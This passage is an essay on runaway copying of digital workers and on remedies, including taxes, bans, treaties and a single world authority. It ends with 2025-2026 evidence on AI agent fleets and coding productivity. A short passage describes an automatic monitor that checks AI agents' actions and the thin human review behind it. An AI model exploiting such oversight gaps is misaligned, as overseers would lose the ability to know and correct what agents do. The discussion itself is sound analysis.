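If eudaemonic agents could grow as fast as anyone else, their share would not have to shrink. Shulman argued on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) that in space they could grow almost as fast. He compared a civilisation of Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, with one of Locusts, who want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can wait to create the happy lives until they have finished expanding, so, like Ruth with her probes, they lose almost no speed. Shulman thought that if the two civilisations split the reachable universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

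A commenter pointed out that this takes a great deal of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter worried that the probes themselves might suffer, perhaps feeling as if they were starving to death when they ran out of energy. Someone answered that probes need to carry mostly fuel, propulsion and shielding, which leaves little room for computation, so any suffering on the way would be small compared with the happiness the survivors went on to create. The worried commenter came to think this was probably right.

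Shulman's argument works because the Eudaimonians pay for happiness at the end of the race. In a market, an owner would have to pay for her workers' happiness while competing, when even a tiny extra cost could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a miserable worker costs $1.00 an hour to run and a contented one costs $1.01. Ruth would hardly notice the difference while rents were high, but once they fell to $1.00, a fleet of a million contented workers would lose $10,000 an hour, or nearly $88 million a year. She could cover the loss from other income, and some customers might pay extra for contented labour, as they do for free-range eggs. Otherwise, the 1 per cent difference in cost would drive her fleet out of the market.

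The same small cost does much less harm when it comes out of an owner's profits. Suppose Karl's wealth grows by 18 per cent a year, and Ruth invests as he does except that she spends a hundredth of each year's growth on making lives better. Her wealth grows by 17.82 per cent a year and takes about 454 years to fall to half of his. Both would run out of room to grow at anything like that rate long before then. So competition quickly removes a small cost that raises the price of something customers can buy more cheaply elsewhere, but a small cost that only slows an owner's growth becomes decisive only if the contest goes on for a very long time.

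Making workers happy might cost nothing if contented workers worked better, but cruelty could also be cheaper. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes an advanced AI that runs huge numbers of small programs similar enough to the pain processes in our brains that we might consider them to suffer. If these programs are useful, the pursuit of profit and power may outweigh concern for their suffering. The essay puts the chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent, but this estimate doesn't count happiness.

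### How to judge a crowded future

People who agreed about all these facts could still disagree about whether Karl's victory was bad, because they might disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes. In the invented numbers below, a welfare score of zero means that a life is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it, and every case includes 10 billion humans.

| Future | Welfare per human | Digital minds | Total welfare | Average welfare |
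|---|---|---|---|---|
| No digital workers | 50 | none | 500 billion | 50 |
| Humans poorer, workers feel nothing | 30 | none | 300 billion | 30 |
| Humans poorer, workers' lives modestly good | 30 | 1 trillion at +1 | 1,300 billion | 1.3 |
| Humans poorer, workers' lives slightly bad | 30 | 1 trillion at −1 | −700 billion | −0.7 |
| Humans richer, workers' lives modestly good | 60 | 1 trillion at +1 | 1,600 billion | 1.6 |

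On a *total* view, the best future is the one with the most welfare overall. In the third row, a trillion modestly good lives more than make up for what humans lose, and 200 billion would have been enough to equal the loss. The total view therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) accepts this conclusion, gives four arguments for it, and says that the opposition rests on a bare intuition that several influences may have distorted.

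Some people find the conclusion less repugnant once "barely worth living" is defined clearly. A reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten argued that even a life with a score of 0.01 is one you would choose to live in addition to your own, and that if you wouldn't, its true score is not above zero. The blog's reply was that the conclusion is repugnant even if the lives are not especially bad, because people have to be sadder and poorer for ever just to fit in as many of them as possible. Hanson's economy is much like this, since pay stays near the cost of running a worker however rich the economy becomes.

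The total view can also favour a future that contains terrible lives. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the trillion workers lives in torment and scores −50, while the other 99 score +1. Each hundred workers still add 49 units, so on the total view this is better than having no workers at all, even though 10 billion of them live in torment. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, a reply to a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses this implication as the Very Repugnant Conclusion. According to the critique, it is more relevant to the future than the ordinary version, because a very large civilisation would probably contain a vast amount of extreme suffering. Someone who doubts that any number of mildly pleasant lives can make up for torment would reject the third row too, unless Karl could show that hardly any of his workers lived in torment.

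A *person-affecting* view asks whether an outcome is better or worse for particular people, and in its simplest form it counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. On that view the second, third and fourth rows are equally bad, because each human loses 20 points in each. Many people who hold the view find it hard to believe that the workers' misery makes no difference, so they add that creating a miserable life is wrong even though creating a happy one benefits nobody. The last row is the best of the five, because the humans are better off. The view's judgement can also change once the workers exist, because they are then particular people too, so someone who saw no reason to create them could have a strong reason not to switch them off.

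On an *average* view, the best outcome is the one with the highest welfare per head, so both the human losses in the second row and the crowd of modest lives in the others make things worse. The last row ranks far below the first, even though every human is richer there and every worker is glad to be alive. Strangely, the view also implies that adding a billion slightly miserable minds to the first row would be much better than adding a trillion whose lives were worth living, because the billion would lower the average only to about 45.

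These views also explain what kind of loss Bostrom means when he calls a shrinking share a disaster. Suppose that human welfare rises to 60 and Karl's workers feel nothing. No human has lost anything, so on a person-affecting view this is good news. On a total view, humanity has gained 100 billion units, but the total lacks the trillion that the workers could have had if they had been minds with modestly good lives. Ruth could reasonably dread the third row, where she and her town are poorer, while a total utilitarian could reasonably hope for it. The utilitarian would see the future with unfeeling workers as the disaster, though Ruth might find it very comfortable.

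Output, wages and the number of workers could be identical in the second, third and fourth rows, so nobody could tell the three apart by those measures. An owner who cared which one she was helping to bring about would need to know whether her workers felt anything and whether they liked it, which she could not learn from the market.

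## Taxes on copies, limits on copying and a single world authority

Ruth's town could tax Karl's workers, or limit how many he runs, without knowing whether they feel anything. Most people who worry about runaway copying have proposed such measures, and their proposals differ mainly in how many governments would have to take part. One country could tax the copies on its own territory, while the most demanding proposal would require a single world authority.

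### Taxing copies

Hanson thought that voters who already disliked genetic engineering and foreign competition would like uploads even less. If the money from his tax on copies went to the people who would otherwise lose out, he expected total wealth to grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads, so almost everyone could end up better off. Identifying the losers would be the hard part. He noted that political systems had often failed to find deals that benefit everyone and could well fail again.

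In the earlier market, N copies produced 100√N dollars an hour, each copy cost $1 an hour to run, and owners ran 2,500 of them. If the government charges 10 cents an hour for each copy, owners run about 2,066. That removes 17 per cent of the copies but less than 1 per cent of the surplus, because the last copies were barely worth running. A tax of $1 an hour per copy would cut the number to 625 and the surplus by a quarter.

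Falling computer prices would soon undo some versions of this tax. A tax equal to the running cost always leaves a quarter as many copies as there would be without it. But if running costs halve every two years, the untaxed number quadruples every two years, so the tax delays growth by only two years. A tax fixed at $1 an hour is much stronger. However cheap computers become, nobody will run more than 2,500 copies, because any further copy would add less than the tax. Owners might respond by running one copy very fast instead of many slow ones, so a tax on computing power would probably be harder to avoid than a tax per copy.

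In a footnote, Hanson observed that his tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. Uploads who earn just enough to live on could pay the tax only if their wages rose, and wages would rise because fewer uploads existed. The objection disappears if the copies are AIs that feel nothing. If they are minds, then on the total view the missing copies are a loss if their lives would have been good and a gain if their lives would have been bad.

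Hanson also warned against taxing uploads especially heavily, because he thought peace depended on uploads sharing institutions and friendships with everyone else. Obedient AIs will not revolt, but their owners can move them to another country to avoid such taxes.

### Limits and bans

A ban on copying would have to cover far more places than a tax. Hanson pointed out that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, somebody would develop uploads somewhere, so a ban would only delay them. Even with a world government, people might copy in secret.

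He thought that postponing the technology would also make things worse. Computers would keep improving during the ban, so the first uploads would run faster and copy themselves more cheaply. They would have a bigger lead over latecomers, and the change would be more sudden, which he thought would risk more military and social instability. He suggested that people might even prefer to speed the technology up for the sake of equality.

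This is a good argument against delaying the first uploads, but it is weaker against a permanent cap on numbers once the technology exists. Whether governments could enforce a cap depends on how easily people could hide copies. Hanson sketched an upload about 7 millimetres tall, running on very advanced computers, that would think about 260 times as fast as a person and use about 16 watts. A billion of them would need 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors, and inspectors would surely notice. A thousand would need no more power than eight electric heaters but would think as much as 260,000 people. So governments could probably use a cap to prevent vast populations, but probably couldn't stop people from running small, fast ones.

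Limits that apply only to digital minds would be harder to write. A law could cap all copies, which would prevent many useful ones that feel nothing, or it could license only designs that experts believe to be unfeeling. Under licensing, owners would have a reason to seek favourable expert opinions, and nobody yet has a test that could prove those opinions wrong.

### Taxing people who save

None of these measures would stop Karl's wealth from outgrowing Ruth's, since he could move his money from copies into land and power stations. Christiano suggested that a majority whose share of wealth was shrinking because others saved more could tax the savers. In the earlier example, expansionists started with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvested 90 per cent of their returns, while everyone else reinvested 50 per cent. At a return of 20 per cent, the expansionists owned half of all wealth after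 about 57 years.

A tax of four-ninths, or about 44 per cent, on the expansionists' returns would prevent this. They would keep about 11.1 per cent a year, reinvest nine-tenths of that and grow at 10 per cent, as fast as everyone else. If they responded by reinvesting everything, they would grow at 11.1 per cent and take more than 400 years to own half.

The tax has to distinguish expansionists from other people. If everyone paid 44 per cent, other people's growth would also fall, to about 5.6 per cent, and the expansionists would still own half of all wealth after about 103 years. Since a tax office can measure how fast a fortune grows but not how much its owner loves expansion, it could take any growth above 10 per cent a year. This would also tax a patient charity and the founder of a small business that doubles in a year. Exempting small fortunes would spare the founder, but Karl might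 then divide his fortune among thousands of small companies.

Economists once had a strong objection to taxes like this, the Chamley-Judd result, which held that governments should not tax capital in the long run. Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that the result does not follow from the models behind it. In Judd's main model, the best long-run tax is substantial if savers are fairly unwilling to move their spending from one year to another. If they are more willing, the best tax falls to zero, but perhaps only after centuries of high rates. This work concerns how to tax capital efficiently, not how to keep one owner from outgrowing another, so it does not support 44 per cent in particular. But it removes a general reason to think that any such tax must be a mistake.

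If 1 per cent of the world's wealth escapes the tax, perhaps in a country that refuses to collect it, and its owners reinvest 90 per cent, they catch up with everyone else after 57 years, just as they would with no tax. If only a hundredth of the expansionists' own money escapes, which is a ten-thousandth of all wealth, they need about 115 years. Even this small leak would make the tax mostly ineffective within a few generations. Countries have already faced a mild version of this pressure. Between 1986 and 1990 most rich countries cut their tax rates, largely because they feared investors would move their money to places with lower taxes.

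Christiano's blunter suggestion was that a large majority could stop the minority. Owners of 99 per cent of the world's wealth do not have to match Karl's strategy if they can forbid it. They would need to act early, though, when there seemed to be little to worry about. Twenty years into the example, the expansionists own less than 5 per cent of all wealth, and everyone else is more than seven times richer than at the start. In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai listed two options if people could not keep up with unaligned AIs by copying their strategies. The world's governments could try to coordinate, or one group could try to gain enough of an advantage to take over the world.

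### Changing what pays

In the same paper as his two scenarios, Bostrom argued that taxes and limits on copying can work only if some authority applies them to the whole world. He first argued against doing nothing, which may tempt people who half believe that whoever wins a competition deserves to. If a plague killed every mammal, he argued, its victory would not be a good thing, even though it had proved the fitter organism.

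One option is to prevent agents who care only about expansion from ever coming into existence. Engineers could probably rule out accidental changes by checking each copied mind against the original before running it. But expansionists could also appear when people combined modules from different minds, enhanced themselves, grew up or met new ideas. To prevent all of that, a society might have to forbid every kind of experiment and reorganisation, and Bostrom thought such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

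Prevention would also come too late. Bostrom thinks that at least some people alive today would upload, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure to spread, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. Obedient AI doesn't change this, since Karl himself may be one of these people. Bostrom still gives prevention a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

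He preferred to change which ways of life are rewarded. He rejected the complaint that this would prop up the weak, because laws and customs already help to determine who counts as strong. He would also leave most non-eudaemonic agents alone. Many would be useful, as other species are to us, and only those that reduced the resources available to eudaemonic agents would be a threat. A ban on outsourcing one's thinking to specialised modules would be expensive, since he assumed that outsourcing is often the most efficient option. A tax on it, combined with a subsidy for whole minds, would confine it to the tasks where it brings the greatest return.

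Bostrom doubted that private spending on lives with music and friendship in them would be enough. Subsidising such lives may seem odd, since people who value them can pay for them themselves, and governments see no special need to tax investment so that people will enjoy themselves more today. Bostrom gave three reasons for his doubt.

The first problem he raised was theft. If expansionists became powerful enough, they could take what others owned, by force or by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would probably lose more than they took because they would be less productive.

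Values could also drift. If one in a thousand of the people who share Ruth's outlook became an expansionist every year, and nobody changed in the other direction, half of them would be expansionists after about 700 years. Bostrom suggested "safety pacts" as a partial defence. Before modifying her own mind, an upload could give a trusted friend, or a copy of herself, the power to undo the change if her earlier self would not have approved of it.

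Finally, the survival of eudaemonic agents is what economists call a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose a million people would each give $100 to ensure that such agents still exist in a thousand years, and a fund to protect them needs $10 million. Together they would give ten times that amount. But each of them knows that her $100, a hundred-thousandth of what the fund needs, will almost certainly not decide whether it succeeds, so she spends the money on something else.

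I think the public-good argument is the strongest of the three if AIs are obedient. Ruth could tell her AI to watch for drift in her successors, and theft would depend on what owners were willing to do. But a million people with perfectly obedient AIs could all decide to keep their $100, unless the AIs could negotiate a contract that bound everyone.

### Why a country's own rules might fail

Suppose that Ruth's country adopts everything Bostrom recommends, while the country next door adopts none of it and puts all its effort into growth. Owners like Karl no longer gain on owners like Ruth at home, but the neighbouring country gains on hers. Bostrom argued that selection would return between countries, and would eventually leave the restrained ones marginal or extinct, or force them to abandon their policies. He added that this could happen quite soon where minds can copy themselves quickly.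 If Ruth's government saw this coming, it might close the clinics long before the neighbour overtook it.

He concluded that only a singleton, a single power at the top, could keep evolution under control, because it would have no outside rival to fall behind. It would also have to stop any group inside it from growing strong enough to overturn its constitution, so he proposed separate tax codes for different types of agent and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous ones. Beyond that, it could be a modest structure that hardly disturbed anyone's life. It could allow new ways of living, since it could still intervene later if one turned out badly.

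Such an authority would need some way to govern settlers on distant stars. Bostrom proposed giving everyone it sent out a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws and a duty to pass that desire on to any descendants. The authority could postpone settling space until it knew how to do this reliably. If AIs are obedient, as assumed here, much of what he needed is already available, and Karl could equip his own ships in the same way.

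Bostrom thought a singleton might come about through better surveillance and lie detection, through diplomacy, or after a series of disasters. He pointed to a long historical trend towards larger political units and warned against judging the prospects by passing events. Kahler (2026), introducing a study of global governance for the Carnegie Endowment, concedes that today's disruption of long-established institutions may make it seem "quixotic" even to predict their future. Bostrom is probably right to give present conditions little weight if copies take centuries to become a problem, but if they begin to outgrow everything else within a decade or two, the institutions that exist at the time will have to deal with them.

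### Whether a treaty would be enough

Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. This breadth makes his conclusion easier to accept but less informative, since almost any lasting arrangement that holds everywhere would qualify. The practical questions are how many countries have to join and how much they have to give up.

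Bostrom described one way a permanent alliance might form. A general war over resources would involve many shifting groups, each looking for allies, and he saw no reason to expect all the eudaemonic agents to be on one side and all the expansionists on the other. If advanced minds could prove that they would never change sides, perhaps by letting others scan and adjust their motives, some eudaemonic agents might join what turned out to be the winning alliance in return for permanent safety. Bostrom thought this was a destructive and dangerous route to a singleton. But if minds can make such promises during a war, governments with obedient AIs might be able to make them before one starts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that superintelligent AI will make "iron-clad contracts" possible between parties who do not trust each other.

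A treaty limited to one subject, such as a tax on very fast growth, would leave its members free to differ about everything else. The number of countries that could safely stay out depends on what drives growth. If every economy earns the same return regardless of size, outsiders with 1 per cent of the world's wealth will eventually overtake everyone who pays the tax.

The result is different if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, as in Forethought's argument about one country outgrowing the rest. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional both to its output and to the share of income it reinvests, and that treaty members reinvest 50 per cent while outsiders reinvest 90 per cent. If the members start with more than about 64 per cent of world output, they grow faster than the outsiders and their lead keeps widening. They would still have to keep the outsiders from trading with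 them or copying their technology. Growth may also never accelerate this much, so it would be rash to design a treaty that relied on it.

Assadi (2023), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, reaches a similar conclusion to Bostrom's but sees more ways to avoid the outcome. He calls a future *evolutionary* if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of agriculture. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he describes one popular view, that farmers displaced hunter-gatherers because farming yields more calories from the same land. Farming communities grew faster and could outfight their neighbours, although farmers' lives were worse in many ways, with more disease and the arrival of slavery.

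*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) likewise argues that for most of history, any innovation that brought a competitive advantage was very likely to spread. It adds that advanced AI could either help people shape the future deliberately or take away whatever chance they have of doing so.

By "chosen", Assadi means chosen beforehand. The people who live in an evolutionary future may well approve of it, since many arrangements work better when participants like them. Karl's galaxy would count as an evolutionary future even though Karl himself wanted it, as long as hardly anyone else did. Assadi leaves open whether such a future is bad, because an unplanned one could turn out well by luck.

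Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, stop the competitive pressure. Coordination is more or less what Bostrom means by a stable alliance. A strong advantage for defenders would let an inefficient country survive. If conquering Ruth's country were never worth the effort and losses, it could keep its clinics and its short working week however rich its neighbours became. It would still lose the race for unclaimed territory.

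Assadi says it is difficult to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these conditions. So anyone who is very confident that humanity will choose its future must also be very confident that at least one of them will hold. If the three are equally likely and independent, each would need a 63 per cent chance to make it 95 per cent likely that at least one holds. That seems high to me for a world government, and the three may well not be independent, since whatever ruined a treaty could also ruin a government.

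Assadi also thinks that we may be free to restrain ourselves only temporarily. If technology eventually approaches the limits of physics while populations keep growing, incomes could fall back to subsistence. Hanson calls the present period of higher incomes the "dreamtime", when people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. Rules that sacrifice growth are easier to adopt during such a period than after it.

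### Bargains between people who want different things

People who want different things from the future may not need a single world authority if they can trade. Forethought imagines that most people want an ordinary sort of utopia, while a small group wants the greatest total welfare. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and each would get almost everything it wanted. Ruth could make a similar deal with Karl. She mostly cares about one town, so she could give up her claim to distant stars in return for his promise to leave the solar system alone.

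Bargains could also improve the lives of digital workers. In the earlier example, a contented worker cost 1 per cent more to run than a miserable one, and competition drove contented fleets out of the market. People who cared about the workers could pay Karl the difference. Forethought expects such payments to be possible even if only a minority cares, provided the improvement is cheap enough.

But trade helps much less when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Forethought gives the example of two people who each think worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship. Either could gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than from a deal with the other. Someone who wants to fill every star system with happy minds has the same problem with Karl. They might agree on a fleet of happy workers that also expands, but if the best design for happiness differs from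 the best design for growth, they can do little except divide the stars.

A willingness to pay for other people's good behaviour also invites threats. If Karl knew that somebody would pay to prevent suffering, he could threaten to build miserable workers he had no other use for. Forethought points out that, on the many moral views that count suffering more heavily than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could do enough damage to outweigh most of the good in the future. It is unsure whether rival groups would agree on a stable legal system that could prevent threats. So large bargains seem to need some of the enforcement they were supposed to make unnecessary.

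The terms of a bargain also depend on when people make it. In the saving example, the spenders would hold 99 per cent of all wealth if they negotiated at the start, but only half if they waited 57 years. A majority that decides by voting may never bargain at all. Forethought warns that such a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. A worldwide law against digital minds might take nothing from most voters but rule out nearly everything a total utilitarian hopes for.

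### What a world authority could do wrong

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least on power-maximizers, but in his 2025 talk he called the remedy scary too. An authority would have to forbid people from creating certain kinds of agents, and might have to limit reproduction, space settlement, new technology and arms build-ups. He compared this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

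People who call for central control usually picture their favourite version of it, he said. They may instead get one that is totalitarian or merely incompetent, or one that acts like an old guild, keeping out newcomers and ending growth, discovery and experiment. Bostrom ended his own paper by warning that a singleton would reduce some risks but increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

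Obedient AI makes that risk worse. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order or change sides. AI police that are intent-aligned to a ruler would do neither. Such AIs could keep a bad constitution in place for a million years, just as they could a good one.

Carlsmith was also unsure that control on this scale is possible. Selection happens at many levels at once, among companies, ideas and the factions inside a government. The authority would have to foresee conflicts within itself, and keep its own values from drifting without freezing them.

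Whether a single world authority is worth the risk depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competition would achieve 40 per cent of what the future could be worth, a good world authority 90 per cent and a tyranny 5 per cent. The authority is the better bet only if its chance of turning out well is above 41 per cent. If competition would achieve only 10 per cent, a 6 per cent chance is enough. Carlsmith thought that a world of power-maximizers might at least be varied, something like an ecosystem, and the more value it contained, the weaker the case for controlling it. He still would not simply let such a world happen, because he found it plausible enough that it would be really bad.

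An audience member suggested tolerating every set of values except the power-maximizers'. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would shrink if only a narrow range of values were dangerous. But if competition pushes everyone somewhat toward maximizing power, the authorities might find no clear group to exclude. A tax on very fast growth avoids this difficulty because it applies to what owners do, so nobody has to inspect their values. Another listener said that Carlsmith's conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies have long done with capitalism. He replied that true answers are sometimes boring, and that the right one might be a suitable mixture of freedom and control.

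| Remedy | Who must join | Problem it answers | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on copies, paid to people who lose out | One country, if owners cannot easily leave | Lost wages, and the number of copies if the tax is high enough | Some lost output; losers are hard to identify |
| Bargains between people with different values | The parties, and someone to enforce the terms | Conflict over what resources are for | Invites threats; achieves little when both sides want as much as possible |
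| Strong defences | Each country for itself | Conquest by richer rivals | Spending on arms; unclaimed territory goes to the fastest |
| Tax on fast-growing fortunes | Nearly every place where owners could put their money | Savers' rising share of wealth | Slower growth; fails within decades if 1 per cent of wealth escapes |
| Ban or cap on copying | Nearly every country | Crowding by digital minds | Lost output; small, fast populations can hide; delay may make the change more sudden |
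| Majority forbids expansion | Owners of most wealth, while they still have it | Savers' rising share, and races for territory | Can suppress what minorities value most |
| Treaty or permanent alliance | Powers with most of world output, or nearly all of it if size brings no advantage | Selection between countries | Binds later generations; members must shut outsiders out |
| Single world authority | Everyone | Selection between countries, and races for unclaimed space | Possible permanent tyranny or stagnation; suppression of new kinds of agent |

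## AI companies in 2025 and 2026: fleets of agents and promises of restraint

Most remedies for runaway copying need rivals to hold back together. The companies that build AI are the closest thing today to Ruth and Karl. They run large numbers of *agents*, which are AIs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In September 2026, several of their leaders argued publicly about whether to slow down. Their experience helps test whether running more digital workers is profitable and whether competitors can agree to restrain themselves.

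### How many agents there are

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

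Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 how many digital workers OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the hardware to run. It first estimated that OpenAI's models produce about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, using one calculation based on the company's chips and another based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends.

Epoch then estimated in two ways how many tokens equal one person's working day. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to roughly 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent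 interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

These count as workers only for tasks that AI can already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. More than a year later, Epoch AI gave six newer models some of its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*.

Chips are the main limit on the number of agents. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are less than a thousandth of the lower figure. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and Epoch AI found that four chip designers took more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of these in 2025. Agents also need electricity, and Epoch AI reports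 that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025.

The cost of running a copy is falling much faster than Hanson assumed. In his example, computer prices halved every two years, but Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. In the hypothetical market for copies described earlier, a thirteenfold fall in running costs would make it profitable to run 169 times as many copies.

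Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that hardware capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. The market is therefore probably closer to the early stage of the invented example, when owners lost a lot by holding back, than to the later stage, when they lost almost nothing.

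### What one company got for its money

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* each completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records of 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

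The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by about 46 per cent. Two other methods gave increases of only 14 and 18 per cent, and the 18 per cent estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate the gain because it grows with practice.

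Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They also worked about one more day a month, which explained at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests.

Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output per developer rose to about 1.7 times its July level, so AI fees per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even if the tools caused all of the extra output, each additional pull request cost around $45, compared with an average of less than $2 in July. The July figure leaves out Cursor, another tool the company was still using, so the true increase in spending was smaller.

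A price of $45 is still low for work that might take an engineer an hour or more, since Epoch puts an hour of debugging at $50 to $100. On these numbers, the company had good reason to keep buying as long as it valued the extra pull requests. He and colleagues did not measure the value of the changes or whether the company's profit rose. They treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry because this company set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain was about 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

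The company also had three times as many pull requests to check, but only 50 per cent more people reviewing them. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues point out that this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

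Anthropic has a similar shortage of human attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there. An automatic monitor checks every action that the company's agents take on its main platform. Raj reports that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from August. Each week the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further review and passes about 50 to people. So even a person with obedient agents might know little about what they were doing on her behalf.

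### More software, but not more users

A company could produce twice as much code without selling any more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

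Adopting the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent. The gap between coding activity and releases was wider for agents that work alongside the developer, which increased lines of code by 741 per cent and pull requests by 65 per cent, but releases by only 20 per cent.

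Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines what came from the stage before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for another. (An elasticity of zero would mean not at all.) If the two inputs matter equally, an assumption made here only for illustration, the output of a stage is

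X = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution and H is human effort, both equal to 1 at the start. Doubling A raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent, and multiplying it by a million does no better. An owner who kept adding agents at the first stage would soon be paying for nearly nothing, unless she also found more people or an AI that could do the later stages.

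With an elasticity this low, more AI makes human reviewers more valuable, unlike in Hanson's simplest growth model. But this estimate was made while AI is weak at the later stages, so it cannot rule out the drop in wages that more realistic versions of his model predict once machines take the remaining jobs. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers expect better AI to remove some of the bottlenecks. Some people have already lost work to AI. In a 2026 survey by Epoch and the polling company Ipsos, one in five American workers said AI now does tasks they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

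Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not increase. A growing share of the apps failed to find even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data are consistent with both explanations.

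### Do the heaviest users win?

If the time people spend on new apps is roughly fixed, developers are like the fishing boats in the earlier example, and Ruth would lose users by holding back. However, the marketplace data do not show that developers who used AI heavily took customers from others, since many of the extra apps attracted hardly anyone.

The single-company study also does not show who wins, because it followed developers inside one firm and not its competitors. To find selection among principals, researchers would have to follow many rival owners for years and check whether those who ran the most agents gained market share or profit. The two studies show that agents increase some kinds of output, but that the increase is much smaller by the time it reaches customers. Running more agents therefore looks less rewarding than it would from the raw output figures alone, but even a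 small reward could matter over many years.

The AI companies are expanding much faster than their customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If those rates continued, Anthropic would take about two years and five months to catch up with a rival that grew at OpenAI's rate but started out spending twice as much. This looks like Karl overtaking Ruth, but it is weak evidence about reinvestment, because both companies also raise money from outside investors. Those investors fund growth in expectation of profits, much as lenders did when Hanson's uploads borrowed to pay for their copies.

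Unlike a software firm, an AI company might also gain by using its agents to build better agents. How much Anthropic gains from this is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions this estimate, at least if the productivity gain is equivalent to employees working faster. It gives a rough guess that making staff five times faster would be enough to double progress. A company that used fewer agents for research would fall behind slowly if Anthropic is right, but quickly if Redwood is right about how productivity translates into progress and staff really were four times as productive.

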